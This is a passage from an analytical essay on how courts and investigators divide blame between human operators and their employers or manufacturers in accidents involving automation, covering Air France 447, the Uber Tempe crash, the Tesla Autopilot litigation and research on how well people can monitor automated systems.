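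The trial judge found that the airline had taken proper care, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in *Nelson v. American Airlines, Inc* (1968). The appeal judges accepted that the flight engineer had checked the autopilot properly before take-off and that the pilots had handled the aircraft correctly. But the airline had called no witness from the ground crew, so it hadn't ruled out that somebody had installed the wrong part or serviced the system badly. The law allowed an inference of negligence in an accident of this kind, and the airline had not rebutted it.

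A judge heard the case without a jury, and the appeal court refused to consider strict liability (liability without fault) because Nelson's lawyers had not raised it at trial. Elish and Hwang are therefore wrong to describe the case as a jury trial and an example of strict liability. The court's actual reasoning is more useful here because it treats the mechanics' work as one cause of the accident. The court could do this easily because the defendant was the airline, which employed both the pilots and the mechanics, so the court never had to choose between them.

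Passengers who sue over an airline flight typically sue the airline, which qualifies the claim that liability falls on pilots. An airline pilot who becomes a moral crumple zone is probably more likely to lose their reputation or career than to lose a lawsuit.

Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that it is extremely rare for a plaintiff to win against an autopilot manufacturer. In one exception, *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had been engaged and had malfunctioned. Crashes usually destroy such evidence. Without it, a plaintiff will struggle to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, and the pilot is still responsible under the regulations. Flight 447 is a valuable case partly because searchers recovered its two recorders from the seabed after 23 months, providing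 a detailed account of what both the aircraft and its pilots did.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew, including three pilots. The captain, who had almost 11,000 hours of flying experience, went to rest at about two in the morning, Universal Time, leaving the two copilots in the cockpit. The younger, aged 32, was flying. The plane was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet and heading for a belt of tropical storms.

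At about ten past two, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and the system that controlled engine thrust disconnected because the speed readings were inconsistent. The younger copilot said he had the controls.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. On an A330, the pilots' sidesticks send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In "normal law", the usual mode, the computers override any command that would stall the aircraft. The failure also made the computers switch to "alternate law", which lacked this protection.

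The aircraft began to roll to the right. The copilot moved his stick from side to side to level the wings and also pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

The stall warning sounded 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds. The copilot selected full thrust and raised the nose again. According to the BEA, neither pilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

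The two sidesticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel the other moving his. The copilot on the left announced that he was taking control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. According to the flight recorder, both later moved their sticks at the same time. In Elish's account, neither knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was now falling at 10,000 feet a minute and its wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees. The warning depended on a measurement of that angle, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the recorded speed was below 60 knots. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he reacted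 by raising the nose, which silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

A warning that sounds when pilots take the correct action is very bad design, but it may not have changed the outcome. The BEA thought that by the time the captain came back, it was "doubtless already too late" to recover the aircraft. If so, only roughly the first hundred seconds matter for judging the pilots' control, and the warning was sounding as it should for about half of that time.

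### Why the pilots didn't recognise the stall

The situation was harder to understand in the cockpit than it looks in hindsight. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the pilots' screens did not show this. Instead, they showed the consequences in a rapidly changing list that one copilot tried to read aloud. The stall warning was a sound, with no visual display to confirm it. Green bars that show a pilot where to point the nose kept disappearing and reappearing, and the BEA thought they might have encouraged the copilot to pull up.

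The stick gave him little help either. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull back further as the speed drops, so the position of the controls warns him that a stall is close. An A330 in alternate law lacks this cue. Certification authorities had accepted its absence because the computers normally prevent stalls, but the pilots of Flight 447 had lost that protection and needed the cue.

Neither copilot had practised flying manually at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had experienced stalls only in basic training and in a few simulator sessions, at low altitude, when they knew a stall was coming. Such training can teach pilots the correct procedure without preparing them for the shock of a real failure at night.

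The BEA studied earlier incidents in which airliners lost their speed readings while cruising. It found that pilots tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, and that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the official procedure. It concluded that another crew might well have ignored the first short warning on Flight 447 too. This is good evidence about what ordinary pilots could do, but the earlier crews had stayed close to their flight paths, and the BEA didn't extend the same judgement to the 54 seconds of continuous warning.

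The uneventful endings of those earlier incidents had been misleading. Air France, Airbus and the authorities knew about the icing, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the probes with a newer model, and the first aircraft received them two days before the crash. The European regulator had confirmed that the failure was serious but decided not to make the replacement compulsory. The probes on Flight 447 did better than the certification standard required.

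The BEA ended by criticizing aviation's "safety model", which assumes that pilots facing a failure will first control the aircraft, then quickly work out what is wrong and find the right procedure. If surprise keeps them from doing the first two, the procedure is useless. In the terms of the freight yard example, the people who planned for this failure had assumed, before any accident happened, that the monitor would react as quickly as an alert person.

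### Two ways to read the same report

American news outlets gave a simpler account. Elish quotes a 2012 CNN article that said the pilots "did not know how to react" and described their "total loss of cognitive control", but mentioned the known problem with the probes only in its second half. She contrasts this with the publicity for the Airbus A320, an earlier model with the same kind of computerised controls, which an expert had promised in 1986 would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

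CNN's phrase about cognitive control comes from the BEA, and the way the BEA set out its conclusions made a pilot-error story easy to write. It first listed the six events that led to the crash: the loss of consistent speed readings and five things the crew did or failed to do. A separate list gave the factors that explained these events, including the lack of training, the missing display, the design of the warning and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. A reporter who used only the first list could write an accurate article about the pilots' five mistakes without explaining why they made them.

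Older reports followed a similar pattern. Elish and Hwang describe a 1934 crash in which both engines of an airliner failed shortly after take-off. Government investigators named the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank as the probable cause. They also found that his supervisors hadn't established how much fuel the aircraft used before putting it into service, and that the fuel gauge didn't work properly, but counted these only as contributing errors. The last human action before a crash is usually the easiest to describe as its cause, and everything that led to that action then seems less important.

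### From acquittal to conviction

French courts spent years considering whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible for the crash. Both faced charges of involuntary manslaughter, which French law allows against companies. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it later went to trial, and in April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved with certainty that these mistakes caused the crash.

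A court could reasonably doubt whether better training would have saved this crew, because others with similar aircraft and training had lost their speed readings and landed safely. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the trial, although they then appealed against it.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines' crews properly. Air France had not given its pilots suitable training or enough information. The crew then faced an "extremely complex failure" they were not prepared for.

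The appeal court treated the pilots' actions as one of the ways in which the companies' failures led to the deaths. If a pilot's mistake instead broke the causal chain between a company's negligence and a crash, the company would almost always have a defence, because poor training causes harm by leading pilots to make mistakes.

The court went further and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. It fined each €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter. That is a trivial sum for firms of their size, and the damage to their reputations is likely to matter more.

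Both companies had consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. Air France had no immediate reaction to the verdict. Airbus (2026) said the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal, and announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. That court reviews questions of law and doesn't retry the facts, so its decision may depend on what counts as a sufficient causal link and is unlikely to give a new account of what happened in the cockpit.

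Another conviction followed on 28 September 2026, when the Paris criminal court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over the loss of an Air Algérie flight on 24 July 2014, which killed all 116 people on board (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026). Swiftair operated the aircraft, an MD-83 (ch-aviation, *French court finds Swiftair guilty of corporate manslaughter*). Automation also contributed to this crash. Investigators concluded that ice had probably blocked pressure sensors on the engines, so the automatic throttle supplied too little thrust, while the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude until the aircraft stalled.

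The crash strongly resembles that of Flight 447, but the automation was still flying as the MD-83 slowed towards the stall, whereas on Flight 447 it had already disconnected. Both fines were the legal maximum, so the matching amounts don't imply that the airlines were equally at fault. In both cases, a court held an airline criminally responsible for a crash in which its pilots had failed to recover from a stall.

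### Did the pilots have a share?

The appeal court held that the pilots had done everything their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them", without denying that they may have made errors. These positions are consistent because, as Porter and colleagues' distinctions make clear, a person can be a cause of an accident without being morally responsible for it. This may be true of a pilot who pulls back on the stick because he is frightened and badly prepared.

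The words "solely and entirely" are harder to defend as a description of who had control. The younger copilot lowered the nose when his colleague asked him to, so he could still respond to at least some reasons. The BEA judged that his colleague's corrections, though imprecise, were enough to manage the situation in the short term. Elish herself writes that the pilots had sufficient information to react, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, but that the system had left them badly placed to use it. They seem to have had some control, though much less than the rules assumed.

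There may be a stronger case for partly blaming the pilots for their decisions before the emergency, when they had time to think, than for their actions during it. The captain left to rest without giving specific instructions for crossing the storms or clearly stating which copilot was in charge. Other aircraft on similar routes that night changed course to avoid the clouds, while Flight 447 turned by only 12 degrees. But nobody can say whether a different route would have missed the ice, or whether clearer instructions would have helped two copilots who didn't realise they were stalling.

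"Solely" also leaves out the regulators, none of which was on trial. European officials had chosen not to require new probes, and certification authorities had accepted controls that lacked the cue. The BEA found that French inspectors checked only about one in 4,000 Air France flights, compared with one in 1,000 at a small long-haul airline. The court may have meant only that nobody else's fault reduced the companies' liability, which is a narrower claim and easier to accept. Taken as a full account of the accident, its finding would shift responsibility from the pilots to two companies but still exclude the regulators.

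On balance, the ruling corrects a mistake. The companies had months to act on the earlier incidents, while the copilots had less than two minutes to respond. But the court also found that nobody else had contributed, which it didn't need to do to convict the companies, and which goes beyond what the investigators established.

The flight recorder stored about 1,300 measurements, but not the airspeed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying. The BEA could say when he pulled back on the stick but not exactly what he was looking at, and its explanations of why he pulled back are hypotheses. They were hard to test because a simulator doesn't reproduce the shock of an unexpected failure, and pilots in one usually have some idea of what is coming.

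A trial can't fill these gaps, because a court has to judge the defendants in front of it on the evidence it has. Neither an acquittal for lack of proof nor a conviction of the pilots' employer establishes whether the pilots were in control. To find out what the copilots could have done, one would need to know how often ordinary crews with the same training, surprised in the same way, lower the nose in time.

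## Driving: the Uber and Tesla crashes in investigations and courts

When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, a camera inside the car was filming the operator behind the wheel, so we know a good deal about what she did. Investigators of the Flight 447 crash, almost nine years earlier, could not tell what the copilot was looking at when he pulled back on his stick. It is harder to judge how much the Tempe operator's actions mattered compared with her employer's.

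On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents to prevent more of them. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

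### The last six seconds

Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. It then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
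| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | One-second delay begins |
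| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. So although she was walking across the road, it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

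With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software determined that Herzberg was in the car's path. Avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. For such emergencies, Uber had built in a one-second delay so that the system could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car couldn't stop in time, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The only alert came a fifth of a second before the car hit her at 39 mph.

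### What Vasquez could have done

Uber's design relied on Vasquez to notice the danger herself, but she looked down at the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before the impact and looked back at the road only about one second before it. She had looked there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap of the route, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

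The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg, but the car was finishing a bend when the system first detected her, and drivers on a bend don't usually look outside their own lanes. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before the impact. A driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped short of her.

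News coverage sometimes gave a much smaller number. 12News, a Phoenix television station, reported that the NTSB had found Vasquez had less than a second to react, which is roughly how long she had after she looked up. Counting only from then leaves out the five seconds when she could have been watching the road, and makes her seem more helpless than she was.

Vasquez was therefore closer to the freight yard monitor who watches a film when there is still time to act than to the one who gets two seconds' warning and needs four. But at the lower end of the range, she would have had only about two seconds to notice a woman in dark clothing, realise that the car wasn't going to brake, and brake herself. Experiments can test whether people can do that after watching a machine drive for a long time.

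The NTSB also judged the Uber operator by two standards. It considered what an attentive operator would have done to decide whether the crash was avoidable, but it called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It added that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If this kind of distraction is typical, the attentive operator is an ideal that Uber should not have counted on. Still, looking at a phone differs from drifting off, because most people can leave a phone in a bag even though they can't stay alert indefinitely just by trying. The NTSB called the 26.5-second look deliberate.

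Headlines overstated the certainty about what she was looking at. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was watching it. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), disputed this in *Demand For Dismissal*, telling prosecutors that she was only listening to the show through the car's speakers and that her personal phone was on the passenger seat. They wrote that the phone near her knee was her work phone, which Uber required her to monitor for messages from headquarters. They also said that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts or shows to stay alert.

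What Vasquez told NTSB investigators complicates her lawyers' account. She said that her personal phone was in her purse, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Data from the tablet showed that she hadn't touched it. But the camera didn't show a phone mounted in the slot by her knee, and no trial tested either version. The difference matters more for Uber than for Vasquez. She was looking away from the road in both versions, but in her lawyers' version she was doing something Uber had told her to do, even though Uber also had a policy against using phones while driving.

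### What Uber controlled

Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic brakes that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes couldn't prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. In the simulations, the brakes prevented a collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, instead of the 0.2 seconds Vasquez got.

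Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, gave the result some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber also overcame the technical obstacles to keeping Volvo's safety systems on. By the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

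Uber also knew that people jaywalk, though its software did not account for this. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. A second person in the car could have spotted Herzberg, and would also have made it awkward for Vasquez to spend a third of the drive looking down.

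The camera that filmed Vasquez could also have helped, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy through these checks. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Finding so many cases with so few checks suggests that phone use was a general problem, though it doesn't show how common it was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had won an award for her performance. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, but had no experience in safety management.

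Uber's managers had months to act, compared with a few seconds for Vasquez, and they had good reason to act each time they caught an operator with a phone. After the crash, they brought back the second operator and installed a camera that triggers an alarm when a driver looks away for several seconds. As far as the NTSB's account shows, they could have done both in 2017.

The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A hurried reporter could base a headline on the first item alone, as happened with the BEA's list for Flight 447. The ranking is hard to justify as a measure of control, because an attentive operator or Volvo's automatic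 braking would probably have prevented the death.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, came close to saying this in a concurring statement. He criticised Vasquez for her phone use, which he blamed on automation complacency. He said Uber had shown the same complacency when it dropped the second person from its cars because everything seemed to be going well.

### The prosecution

The county attorney in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

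That request was sensible, because the video from the car looked much darker than the road had been. But it covered only the operator's last few seconds. Polk recommended no further work on who had removed the second operator or disabled Volvo's automatic braking. The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture more than eight months later, after prosecutors had ruled out charging the company.

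In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which according to ABC15 carried a minimum of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

At the hearing, the prosecutor Tiffany Brady said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But Uber also required her to watch the automation, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, record unusual events on the tablet, and take over in an emergency. Recording events meant looking away from the road, at least briefly. Watching the road was the most important of these tasks, but Brady's description leaves out how Uber had arranged the work.

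Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, argued that Uber should share the blame. He said a crash was inevitable with one employee alone in the car. According to 12News, he told the court that everybody involved was responsible, including the state, Uber, Herzberg and Vasquez herself.

Vasquez's plea to endangerment fits the facts better than the original charge of negligent homicide. Endangerment means exposing someone to a serious risk, which she certainly did by looking away from a road where people might be crossing. Negligent homicide means causing a death. On the NTSB's figures, she would probably have saved Herzberg by looking up, but that is less certain.

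The sentence was fairly mild, but no court examined Uber's part in the same way. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, so no civil jury had to divide responsibility between the company and its employee. Vasquez is a moral crumple zone only in the weaker sense, because she made a real mistake and deserved some blame. She was also the only person convicted over a death that her employer had more opportunities to prevent.

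### Key Largo: a driver and a manufacturer

In another case, a jury did divide responsibility between a driver and a company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

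Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla in federal court in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about the danger of relying on it. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the case raised questions about whether the system should have stepped in and whether it had made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention.

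Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that it had warned him. According to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries, Tesla pointed to the owner's manual and to messages that appear on the screen when a driver turns on Autopilot. These tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to override the system at any time.

Much of the disagreement is about what a warning can do. McGee didn't need a manual to know that he should watch the road at 62 mph, and he chose to reach for the phone, which is strong evidence against him. But a manufacturer can predict that some drivers will look away from a car that steers itself, however often it tells them not to, and it can design the car to detect this. About two years before McGee dropped his phone, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers of such systems find better ways to sense when drivers had stopped paying attention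 and to alert them. The recommendation followed a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot.

The plaintiffs also used public statements about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, which Tesla later complained had misled the jury. In its report on Tempe, the NTSB had observed that names such as "Autopilot", and similar ones from Nissan and Volvo, can add to public confusion about what cars can do. That observation supports the general argument about marketing, but it doesn't show what McGee himself believed. A driver who understood Autopilot perfectly might still have reached for his phone.

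In August 2025, the jury assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. Tesla owed about $243 million. Electrek (2026) called the verdict the first major victory for plaintiffs against Tesla in a wrongful-death case about Autopilot.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing in a 71-page motion that the verdict defied Florida law, due process and common sense. She refused on 20 February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's finding that Autopilot contributed to the crash (Bolado, 2026, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*). She also found that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Her ruling establishes that a reasonable jury could blame Tesla on this evidence, but leaves open whether every jury would and whether 33 percent was the right share.

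### Who owes what

According to news reports, the $243 million consisted of $43 million in compensatory damages, which pay for the victims' losses, and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant. It isn't always clear from the reports whether the $43 million was the whole loss or only Tesla's share of it.

The $43 million must be Tesla's 33 percent share of the loss, because Tesla's total bill is $243 million. If $43 million were the whole loss, Tesla would owe only about $14 million of it, and its total bill would be $214 million. The whole loss must therefore have been about $130 million, of which McGee's share was about $87 million.

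The judgment is against Tesla, so it doesn't order McGee to pay that $87 million. In this case, his share mainly reduces what Tesla owes. How much of it the victims receive depends on what they can recover from him separately, and few drivers have anything like that much money or insurance.

Only Tesla has to pay the punitive damages, so it pays far more than McGee's whole share of the losses, although the jury thought McGee was about twice as responsible. Someone who saw only the size of the award could easily conclude that the jury mainly blamed the car. Tesla could have paid much less by accepting a $60 million settlement that it turned down before the trial.

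Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, with support from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia and several business groups. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. With Tesla's compensatory damages at $43 million, that cut would reduce the punitive damages to $129 million and the total to about $172 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed it among its cases.

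### Drivers charged alone

In December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, another Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit a car, killing two people. In 2022 prosecutors charged the driver, Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. Newsday reported that this was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partially automated driving system.

In both crashes, a Tesla on Autopilot went through an intersection when it should have stopped. But the question in *California v. Riad* was whether the driver had committed a crime, whereas in *Benavides* it was how much of the harm Tesla should pay for. Someone who knew only the California charge might think that Autopilot crashes are the driver's fault, and someone who knew only the Florida verdict might think that Tesla shares the blame. Part of that difference comes from one case being criminal and the other civil,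 regardless of what the two drivers did.

Charging the driver may be fair. A driver using Autopilot has agreed to watch the road, and a watchful driver can usually avoid running a red light. To decide whether Riad could have avoided it, a court would need to know where he was looking, how long the light had been red, and what he had reason to expect from the car.

The case against a driver is stronger when the driver has overridden the automation, as a driver in Texas did, according to a 2026 NTSB finding. Someone who overrides a system has gone back to driving, at least for the function they took over. What the car then does follows from the driver's own choice, so even a wide boundary would leave the driver at the centre. The driver might still have an excuse if they overrode the system by accident or wrongly believed that the car would keep braking for obstacles. Without such an excuse,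 it would be right to blame the driver, and a mistake to call them a moral crumple zone just because the car had automation.

### Why criminal and civil cases draw different boundaries

The NTSB considered more parties than any other body that examined these crashes. In Tempe it examined the operator, her employer, the pedestrian and the state, and it also criticised federal regulators. It could do this because it wasn't going to punish anyone or make anyone pay damages. The Florida jury considered the driver and the manufacturer. In Arizona, Vasquez and Uber were both possible defendants at first, but after Polk ruled out charging the company, the prosecution concerned only Vasquez's conduct.

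American prosecutors can charge several people over the same crash, and they can also charge a company, which is why Polk had to consider Uber. French courts convicted both Air France and Airbus over Flight 447. But a criminal court has to decide separately whether each defendant is guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, and it can't find someone 33 percent guilty. It usually also has to decide what each defendant knew or should have known.

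Criminal negligence is easier to prove against an operator. Prosecutors had video of Vasquez looking down and a policy that prohibited her from using a phone. At Uber, one manager may have known about the phone violations while another approved the change to a single operator and engineers elsewhere designed the one-second delay. Each could have been somewhat careless without any being careless enough to convict. Polk gave no reasons, so we don't know whether she thought this way, but a prosecutor could reasonably have doubted that a jury would convict.

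A judge can still consider other people's failures when sentencing a defendant. Rachel Mitchell, the Maricopa County attorney, said that Vasquez's sentence reflected "mitigating and aggravating factors". Those factors may include Uber's conduct, but considering it at sentencing doesn't produce a public finding about the company. A plea bargain also makes such a finding less likely, because there is no trial at which the defence could question Uber's managers.

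A civil jury can divide fault among several parties because damages can be split. It also needs less proof than a criminal jury, typically that a claim is more likely true than not. Plaintiffs have a reason to look beyond the driver, because a company can pay much more. This leads them to consider more parties than a prosecutor might, though not necessarily to place responsibility more accurately. They have more reason to sue manufacturers with money than people who may have had some control but can't pay or are hard to sue.

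The percentages are also less exact than they look. The jury had no formula for dividing responsibility 67 to 33 between a driver's decision to reach for a phone and a company's decision about a warning system, and the split doesn't show which of Tesla's choices the jury blamed. But it records that more than one party was responsible, which a criminal verdict on one defendant can't do.

These cases can show where courts set the limits of responsibility, but not how often automation or its operators are to blame. Prosecutors and plaintiffs' lawyers choose which crashes to pursue, mostly fatal ones with good evidence, and many of those cases then settle out of court. Ordinary crashes can be quite different. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber.

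## Measurements of how much an operator can control

Accident and court records rarely show how much an operator could have controlled. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB worked out how much time an attentive driver would have had to react, but not how often people who have been watching a machine are that attentive. Psychologists and engineers have tried to measure operators' control by asking pilots what they were thinking about, timing how long drivers take to resume control, and calculating how much an operator's decisions add to the machine's.

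### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the human's part in it harder. Designers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to. Operators are left with the rest, typically watching the system and taking over when it fails. They have to do these difficult tasks without the daily practice that the easier ones used to give them.

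Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when he takes over. If a reading then looks strange, he can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or his own last correction was clumsy. He also needs more skill than usual, because he is taking over when something has gone wrong.

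Mental skills fade when people don't use them often. Well-learned physical skills, such as scanning instruments and handling controls, tend to last better than mental ones, such as keeping track of an aircraft's position without a map display. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

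An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over from automation within seconds can't prepare this way and has to act on very little information.

Experiments on vigilance going back to 1950 suggest that monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge concluded from them that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. They can make the operator write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company installed the computer because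 it makes better decisions than a person, since the person then can't reliably tell when its decisions are wrong.

She concluded that a process that can fail within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. This matters for blame because, on this view, a company that relies on a human to catch such failures has made a mistake before the operator starts work.

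Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements of its own. The argument is strong because much of it follows from how designers divide the work. But we can't use it to predict how inattentive a particular operator will be, and her half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, while cockpits are usually busier.

### What pilots think about when things go well

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) put 18 working airline pilots, who averaged about 11,000 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each pilot flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport that required crossing two points at assigned altitudes, the second also at an assigned speed. The pilots could let the computer plan and fly the descent or do more of the planning themselves.

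Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated (such as dinner). Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task (27 percent of answers, versus 50 percent with less automation) and more about the rest of the flight (56 percent, versus 29 percent). This is what automation is supposed to achieve. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels.

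Whether the flight was going well mattered more. When pilots were on course to meet an altitude or speed target, 21 percent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7 percent when they were about to miss one. Unrelated thoughts made up 25 percent of answers when neither pilot was operating the automation and 2 percent when one of them was. Casner and Schooler inferred that removing the remaining bugs from cockpit automation might simply make pilots' minds wander more. If so, operators of more reliable systems will be less prepared when those systems fail.

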